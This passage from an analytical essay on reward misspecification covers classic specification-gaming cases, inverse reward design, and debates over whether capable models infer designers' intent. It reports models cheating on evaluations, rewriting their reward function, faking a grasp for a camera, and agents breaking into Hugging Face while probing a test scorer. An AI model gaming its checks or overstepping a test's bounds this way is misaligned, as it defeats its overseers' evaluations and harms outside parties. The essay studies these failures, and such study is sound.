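The hidden assumption in a reward function can also be about the physical surroundings. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell) describes an attempt to use ten transistors to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal. A computer configured each candidate as a real circuit and measured its output. The reward rose with the strength of the signal and with how steadily it kept to a target of 25,000 cycles per second.

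Some circuits scored well without generating any steady signal. They had amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The reward relied on the assumption that a steady output must originate in the circuit. The experimenters gave no credit for frequencies of 60 cycles per second or less, to exclude interference from the 50-cycle British mains supply, but they hadn't anticipated interference from the computers.

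As with the Lego brick, the reward was flawed partly because it had to accommodate a weak search. Transistors almost never oscillate by chance, and evolution made no progress when the reward required oscillation from the start. Bird and Layzell report that Layzell therefore had to reward strong output even if it was only noise, which favoured amplifiers.

In 10 of the 20 runs, the same reward produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Their signals were at least twice as strong as those of the radios, so they probably scored higher, and a longer search might have replaced the radios with oscillators. Some of the real oscillators also depended on their surroundings and stopped working when a nearby soldering iron was unplugged.

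No amount of searching in simulation would have produced the radio, because a simulation contains only the signals its programmers put in. Testing in hardware gave the search access to whatever signals were present in the room. In this case, the range of options mattered more than how thoroughly the algorithm searched them.

### Clicks and watch time

Engagement metrics in recommender systems are a commercial example of misspecification. YouTube originally designed its recommendations to increase views, which assumed that people click on videos they will be glad to have watched. In a 2012 post, the company said that the old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks rather than for keeping viewers engaged. It switched to watch time, which assumes instead that people spend longest on what they value most.

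People did much of the search. Uploaders tried out titles and thumbnails, and the ranking system promoted the ones that drew clicks, so the case resembles the cobra bounty more than the boat race. A site with few uploaders and little data would probably have turned up fewer misleading thumbnails, though this is a guess. The harm is also harder to establish than in the other cases. Anyone can see that a boat is going in circles, but a viewer may either value or regret an hour spent watching videos.

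### Frontier models in 2025 and 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

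The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. METR had said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger figures shouldn't be taken literally. But all three figures would be the same for a model that never cheated, and the scoring rule could make this much difference only if the model cheated on many tasks. Passing a task is a proxy for being able to do it, and the hidden assumption is that a model passes by doing the work.

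A much more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a test of cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. If so, pursuing a score led them to break into a real company's systems. METR inferred this motive from what the agents wrote and did, and a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its behaviour.

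The incident resembles a possibility that Krakovna and colleagues raised in 2020. They argued that exploits of simulator bugs are relevant to the real world because they stem from false assumptions about the environment, which designers can also make about real systems. They imagined a traffic-routing system whose designers had wrongly assumed that the road network's software had no security flaws.

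A weaker agent would probably have failed to break into Hugging Face, even with the same interest in the scorer. This supports the view that more able agents can break more of a designer's assumptions, but it doesn't show that they are more inclined to. The reward also wasn't the only possible cause, because a properly sealed test would have kept the same agents from doing harm outside it, however badly the scorer was designed.

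Published cheating rates have both risen and fallen across successive models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it reported that both were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks prone to them. Anthropic measured this itself, but Zhong and colleagues also found less cheating in Sonnet 4 than in Sonnet 3.7 on their impossible tests. In Luo and colleagues' audit of later models, the rate rose steeply and then fell sharply.

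### Failures without a count of successes

The main weakness of the classic cases is how people collected them. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on researchers' mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. Krakovna and colleagues assembled around 60 examples from existing lists and contributions. Neither group counted the rewards that worked, though even the report on the boat says that imperfect proxies often work well. Sixty failures would be a rate of 60% among 100 rewards and 0.06% among 100,000, and readers can't tell from the lists which figure is closer.

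Lehman and colleagues believe that the most common source of surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. This doesn't establish how many experiments contain a surprise, and they suggest surveying researchers to find out.

The record also leaves out failures, because researchers usually fix a faulty reward and publish only the final experiment. The lists may therefore lead readers to underestimate how often first attempts at a reward fail and overestimate how often finished ones do.

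The lack of recorded successes is an even bigger problem for the claim that stronger optimisation amplifies hidden assumptions. Testing that claim requires the failure rates of weak and strong optimisers on comparable rewards, and a list of failures provides neither rate. The number of reports could also grow because more people use capable models and look for reward hacking, even if each model hacked no more often than its predecessors.

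The cases also have different causes. The boat's designers used a game's score as the reward, the brick's designers chose the wrong reference point, and the aircraft simulator had a bug. All three involve a hidden assumption, but their remedies have little in common. Thinking more carefully about the goal would have helped the boat's designers, but not the aircraft's, because they already knew exactly what they wanted.

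Most of the recorded failures were harmless, and designers usually fixed them, though sometimes only after several attempts. Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, and scored each one by the height its centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground, and got creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

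In another project, physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put every atom at the same point, which their energy model allowed. After they corrected the model, the search found another physically impossible arrangement, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

These designers could see that a result was absurd and easily run the search again. But people can't always see what has gone wrong. In one case on Krakovna and colleagues' list, people watched a simulated hand and judged whether it had grasped an object, and the agent learned to hover the hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. Rerunning a test also can't undo a break-in at another company.

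The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) graded 19 formal studies of worrying behaviour in AI systems. Three of the researchers scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole behaviour, and whether its findings would apply outside the test. No study got the top mark on the last criterion.

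In their review, Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence that models hack their rewards as "weakly plausible", based on two studies. The grade reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, and they stress that it is not a probability. Denison and colleagues found that models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward function, though less than 1% of the time. Further training designed to stop this didn't eliminate it. Bondarenko and colleagues found reasoning models gaming their instructions, although the reviewers questioned the study's prompts and its definition of gaming. Both studies used artificial conditions. The grade would fall to "speculative" under stricter scoring and stay the same under more generous scoring.

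Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, so their sample, like the case lists, probably favours striking positive results. They point out that the evidence was weak despite this bias, which is a fair defence of their cautious grade, but two studies are too few to judge the whole subject well. The review also covers only whether models hack rewards at all, and leaves out the controlled comparisons of model size and training that bear most directly on optimisation strength.

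The systems in the review date from mid-2025 or earlier, before GPT-5.6 Sol and the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in affected a real company, so this kind of harm can occur outside a test. But nobody varied the agents' ability, training and scorer separately, so it's unclear from the incident how much each contributed.

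## Whether capable systems supply what the reward leaves out

The agents that broke into Hugging Face could almost certainly have said, if asked, that OpenAI didn't want them to. If systems used such knowledge to fill the gaps in a reward, designers would need to specify much less. The doubt about relying on systems to do this starts from an older argument that nobody can write down everything that matters.

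### A rescue that goes wrong

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a mindless device, the Outcome Pump, that keeps resetting time until the kind of outcome its user asked for occurs. The user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building where his mother is trapped. The device doesn't accept English, so he identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, away from the centre.

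The device also has a regret button, and every request includes a strong preference against futures in which the user presses it, but a burning beam kills him before he can press it. Forbidding explosions wouldn't have been enough, because his mother could still have fallen from a window and broken her neck. He also cares about her health, whether the rescue traumatises her and, to a lesser degree, the family dog. It never occurs to him to blow up the building, so he doesn't notice that his request allows it. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

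The danger of the wish depends on how strongly the pump optimises it. The pump multiplies each future's ordinary probability by its chance of escaping a reset, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the mother has about a 90% chance of staying inside, 5 metres from the centre, a 10% chance that firefighters carry her 50 metres away, and a one-in-a-million chance that an explosion throws her 200 metres. If the chance of escaping a reset is proportional to distance, the probability of a rescue rises to 53%, while the probability of the explosion is only about 1 in 50,000. If the chance of escaping a reset instead grows tenfold with every 10 metres, the explosion becomes ten billion times likelier than the rescue. The wish omits the same things in both cases, so Yudkowsky's conclusion is too strong for mild optimisation.

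Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) adds that losing one part of human values can make the rest worthless. A mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition might replay a single excellent experience for ever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not real discoveries, might spend eternity enjoying false ones. Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would. The essay gives little of the argument for this conclusion, which he says relies on about 75% of his earlier posts on the same blog. Its examples also assume a mind that controls the whole future, and the same flaw would do little harm in a mind that controlled only its own spare time.

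### Contracts with missing terms

Lawyers and economists face a similar problem with agreements between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. It looks complete, but neither party means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. A complete contract would cover every possible state of the world, and people can't normally write one. Several of the reasons also apply to rewards:

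| Why contracts leave things out | Why rewards do | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The parties can't think of everything | Neither can the designer | The vase in front of the dust |
| More drafting costs too much | More engineering costs too much | Training a boat-racing agent on the game's own score |
| A court couldn't verify the term | No known method can teach it to the system | The well-being of an online community |
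| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward | Retraining a reward model on fresh labels |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Yet incomplete contracts usually work, because courts and shared customs supply implied terms. For example, a judge could excuse a farmer from a contract after a hurricane even if no clause does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI systems that fill gaps as people do, by interpreting an instruction in light of the norms around it.

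The farmer has an incentive to respect the implied terms, since a court can make him pay and his customers can go elsewhere. An AI system could predict a judge's ruling perfectly and gain nothing by complying with it. The designer sets the system's goal, so in principle they share it. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that once the stated reward differs from what the designer wants, each can do better by its own standard at the other's expense. This can happen even with ordinary systems that are far from able to rewrite their own reward or manipulate people.

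### What behaviour can't reveal

A designer could have the system infer a reward from what people do instead of writing one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can't infer what someone wants from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

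Suppose a man outside a burning building shouts for help. He may want his mother rescued and be acting sensibly. He may want her dead but always do the opposite of what would serve his aims. Or he may want nothing and shout by reflex. Each explanation can fit everything he ever does, given the right assumption about how his aims lead to actions. Watching him for longer or asking him what he wants won't show which is correct, because the proof already assumes that the observer can perfectly predict his behaviour, including his answers.

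Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do in ambiguous cases, is little help here. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the description, so the explanation in which the man wants his mother dead is about as simple as the one in which he wants her rescued. The explanation in which he wants nothing may be simpler than either. Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal because simplicity depends on the language of the description, and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

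The observer therefore needs an assumption that observation alone can't supply, for example that people usually try to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. The theorem shows that greater intelligence won't supply them by itself, but they may be quite simple, so it doesn't show that supplying them is hard.

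### Models that already know what people want

Language models learn from text full of people's judgements about one another, and by 2023 they could answer many everyday moral questions sensibly. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that this ability is evidence that alignment is easier than researchers at MIRI had expected. He accepts that they never thought an advanced AI would fail to understand human values. But he says they described two difficulties: specifying a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones, and getting an AI to pursue it. He thinks GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the first.

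Anyone can ask such a model whether blowing up the building is a good way to rescue someone, and read the answer. Barnett considers this much more useful than knowledge hidden inside a system that might lie or say nothing. He thinks the answers need only be about as reliable as an ordinary person's, because Yudkowsky's story requires only the judgements the user would make himself. On this view, the complexity of human values means only that engineers should have AI systems learn them, instead of writing them by hand.

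Barnett also points to a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI about the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called the scene a fairly realistic depiction of AI. Barnett doesn't expect near-future systems to fail dramatically at tasks like this.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences. He made the same point in a preface he added to his own essay in 2024, saying that the complexity of human values matters because of how much must go into an AI's preferences, whatever it can predict. Another participant summarised Barnett's answer as a short piece of code that asks GPT what is good. A critic objected that code for phoning a stranger to ask the same question would be just as short, and that nobody thinks this would solve alignment.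 Others thought the comparison unfair, because a stranger would be slow and lack context, while a language model inside the system could follow its whole train of thought. This reply deals well with speed and context, but a language model that shares the system's reasoning may also share its mistakes.

In a comment, Vojta Kovarik agreed that current language models care about people's preferences, but worried that this might not survive a large increase in optimisation pressure. Experiments give some support to this worry. A model that scores outcomes on request can serve as a reward model, so it could be overoptimised like the reward models that Gao and colleagues tested.

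A model may also know the designer's intention without acting on it. On the impossible tests of Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 was given the specification and told to follow it, but it usually cheated. On one set of tasks, a clearer instruction almost eliminated the cheating, which suggests that the model could do what the researchers wanted and that whether it did depended largely on the wording.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it. He finds it more plausible that good behaviour generalises naturally, as people would expect it to in a human. He adds that GPT-4 being easy to align doesn't immediately imply that systems smarter than people will be.

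### Reward as a training signal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward changes a system's network so that the system becomes more likely to repeat rewarded actions in similar situations. He disputes the assumption, behind many worries about flawed rewards, that a trained system will try to get as much reward as possible.

Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network processes information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and put it away. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward, but Turner sees no reason for it to press the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek it. He defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to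 completing the task without getting the reward, and he doesn't expect training to produce one by default.

Turner disputes the objection that training will produce systems that want reward because it selects them for earning it. Turner argues that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they didn't come to want this above all else. Selection for reward also favours anything that always accompanies it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours seeking the goal or seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Theorems guarantee that certain algorithms find the best policy for a reward, but Turner says their conditions fail in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

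If Turner is right, a flawed reward does harm mainly through the behaviour it strengthens in training. A dust robot that never tipped out its bin during training would have no motivation to start, even if it worked out that doing so would earn more reward. But if it tipped out the bin once by accident, the reward would make it more likely to do so again, so Turner's argument doesn't rule out reward hacking.

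He made this distinction explicit in December 2025, after people asked whether cheating by recent language models had refuted him. He replied that these models usually find unintended ways to satisfy a task's specification, whereas his essay was about systems that pursue the reward signal itself. As evidence that the models don't pursue that signal, he cited the experiment by Denison and colleagues in which models seldom rewrote their reward function. He had also become less confident, because a language model already knows what reward is when reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore reason about earning reward from the start, and training can strengthen that reasoning.

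Critics argue that an algorithm that merely reinforces past actions can still produce a system that seeks reward. In a game where only one of two levers gives a reward, a network with no memory learns to pull that lever. If the reward moves to the other lever, the network keeps pulling the first one until someone retrains it. But a network that has a record of its recent rewards, and is trained on a game in which the reward sometimes moves, can learn to switch levers after, say, five failures in a row. Its behaviour then follows the reward without further training.

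Turner allows for something similar when training covers many tasks. Trying to earn reward helps with all of them, unlike a skill such as putting away rubbish, which helps with only one. Developers now train language models on large collections of tasks, where working out what the scorer checks is often useful. A model that learns to do this may look for flaws in a new scorer without valuing reward for its own sake.

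His argument also doesn't cover search outside the model. Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring output whatever the model was trying to do, as AIDE did when it chose the lookup table over the real compiler.

### Reward as evidence of intent

A system can also pursue what its designer wants by treating the written reward as evidence about the true one, as in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She thinks only of grass and dirt when she writes the reward, but the robot then encounters lava. Her reward doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that took the reward literally might drive straight in.

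The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. For each possible true reward w, the robot calculates

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | w) × P(w).

The last factor, the *prior*, is how plausible w was before the robot saw Alice's reward. The factor before it is large if, in the training environment, her reward produces behaviour that scores well under w compared with the behaviour other rewards would have produced. A parameter β represents how good the robot believes Alice is at designing rewards.

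Suppose the training map has a dirt path of eight steps and a shortcut of six steps, three of them on grass. Alice's reward sends the robot along the dirt. Each step is worth −1 to her, or −3 if it is on grass and she dislikes grass. The dirt path is therefore worth −8 to her either way, while the shortcut is worth −12 if she dislikes grass and −6 if she doesn't mind it. Suppose also that β is 1, and that she could have written only two rewards, one for each path. She would then choose the dirt reward 98% of the time if she disliked grass and 12% of the time if she didn't mind it. A robot that started with even odds on the two possibilities would now assign an 89% probability to her disliking grass.

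The robot has still learned nothing about lava. The training map had none, so every possible view of lava fits Alice's reward equally well. Suppose the robot thinks a lava square might be worth −10, 0 or +10 in addition to the cost of the step, with equal probability. On a new map, it can take five steps, two of them across lava, or nine steps on dirt:

| True value of a lava square | Across the lava | Around it |
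|---|---|---|
| −10 | −25 | −9 |
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| +10 | 15 | −9 |
| Average | −5 | −9 |

A robot that is uncertain about the intended reward will still cross the lava if it maximises the average over the rewards it considers possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case, which is to go around. In their simulations, this reliably kept the robot off the lava when it could identify each type of terrain, and it also helped when the robot had no way to recognise lava. The robot did worse when the designer based the reward on a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. It considered only rewards that were weighted sums of its raw observations, and the classifier's labels were not weighted sums of those observations. The robot therefore had to find a reward that matched the intended behaviour as well as work out how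 uncertain to be about it.

The method can fail if the prior excludes the truth. If the robot considers only 0 and +10 possible, the worst case for crossing the lava is −5, so it will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, and considers only rewards that are weighted sums of the three. Probably no such reward describes what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, also assumes a weighted sum of features chosen in advance.

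The robot's model of Alice's mistakes is another assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say observation can't supply. With β at −1, the robot assumes Alice tends to write rewards that defeat her own purposes, and the same evidence makes it 98% sure that she doesn't mind grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer is roughly competent and makes no systematic errors, which is sensible but won't always be true.

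A cautious robot can also miss good outcomes. If it plans for the worst case, it will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that such a system will need to ask its designer questions, which works only if she can judge the answers.

Inverse reward design moves the hidden assumption from the reward to the prior. This is an improvement, because the prior only has to include the true reward among many candidates, while a robot that takes its reward literally needs that reward to be right. But a stronger planner could still exploit an error in the prior, because the plan that does best under every reward the robot considers may be terrible under one it doesn't consider.

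### Assumptions in the case for catastrophe

In 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, criticised the prediction that AI systems will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity. He said that pessimists mistake a vague conceptual argument, "one that masks many hidden assumptions", for definitive proof. One such assumption is that a model pursues a single, coherent, narrow goal and plans everything around it. According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much more psychologically complex. He still regards a more moderate version of the danger as real.

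His criticism also bears on the argument about rewards, because Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump and the optimisers in the theorems of Cross and colleagues each have a single goal by construction. A coding agent might see that seizing more computers would improve its chance of finishing a program, and still just write the program. This could happen if training has shaped how it writes code without giving it the goal of making success as likely as possible.

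Critics answer that flexible planning towards an outcome is what makes an agent powerful. Even if one developer builds a system that doesn't work this way, another could build a stronger one that does. That is a reason to worry about what developers may build later, but it isn't evidence about the systems that present training produces. Amodei's evidence comes from existing models, so it doesn't show how later ones will behave, and he leads a company that sells such models. The break-in at Hugging Face also shows that a system can be dangerous without one lifelong goal, since the agents there only went too far in trying to satisfy the scorer of a single test.

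### What training decides

Much of the disagreement is about whether a system uses extra ability to find reward or to work out what its designer meant. Training doesn't favour either use when the reward matches the designer's intention, because both can earn the same reward. When the reward conflicts with that intention, training favours whichever behaviour earns more reward.

Suppose developers train a coding model on 1,000 tasks, and ten of them have tests that are easier to trick than to pass honestly. The model can learn to program well and read specifications carefully from the other 990. It can also learn from the ten to look for what the tests miss, but only if it tries a trick and earns reward for it. Whether this happens can depend on a few examples of cheating earlier in its training, as in the number-puzzle experiment of Khalifa and colleagues. The proportion of flawed tasks therefore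 doesn't determine how much the model will cheat.

A commenter on Barnett's essay thought the answer depends on which of the goals that do well in training is simplest to specify, given what the model already knows. A model that understands both people and tests might represent "what these people want" and "what the scorer checks" about equally easily. If so, a modest change in training could determine which one it pursues. This would fit the sharp rise and fall in cheating across successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though changes in the test conditions may also explain some of it.

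Better programming could also explain the smaller gaps that Zhao and colleagues found in more capable models. A more direct test would use tasks where reward and intent conflict, and vary a model's ability while keeping its training the same. People would have to be able to detect the conflict, because trainers who can't tell a good result from one that only looks good will reward both, however well the model understands the difference.
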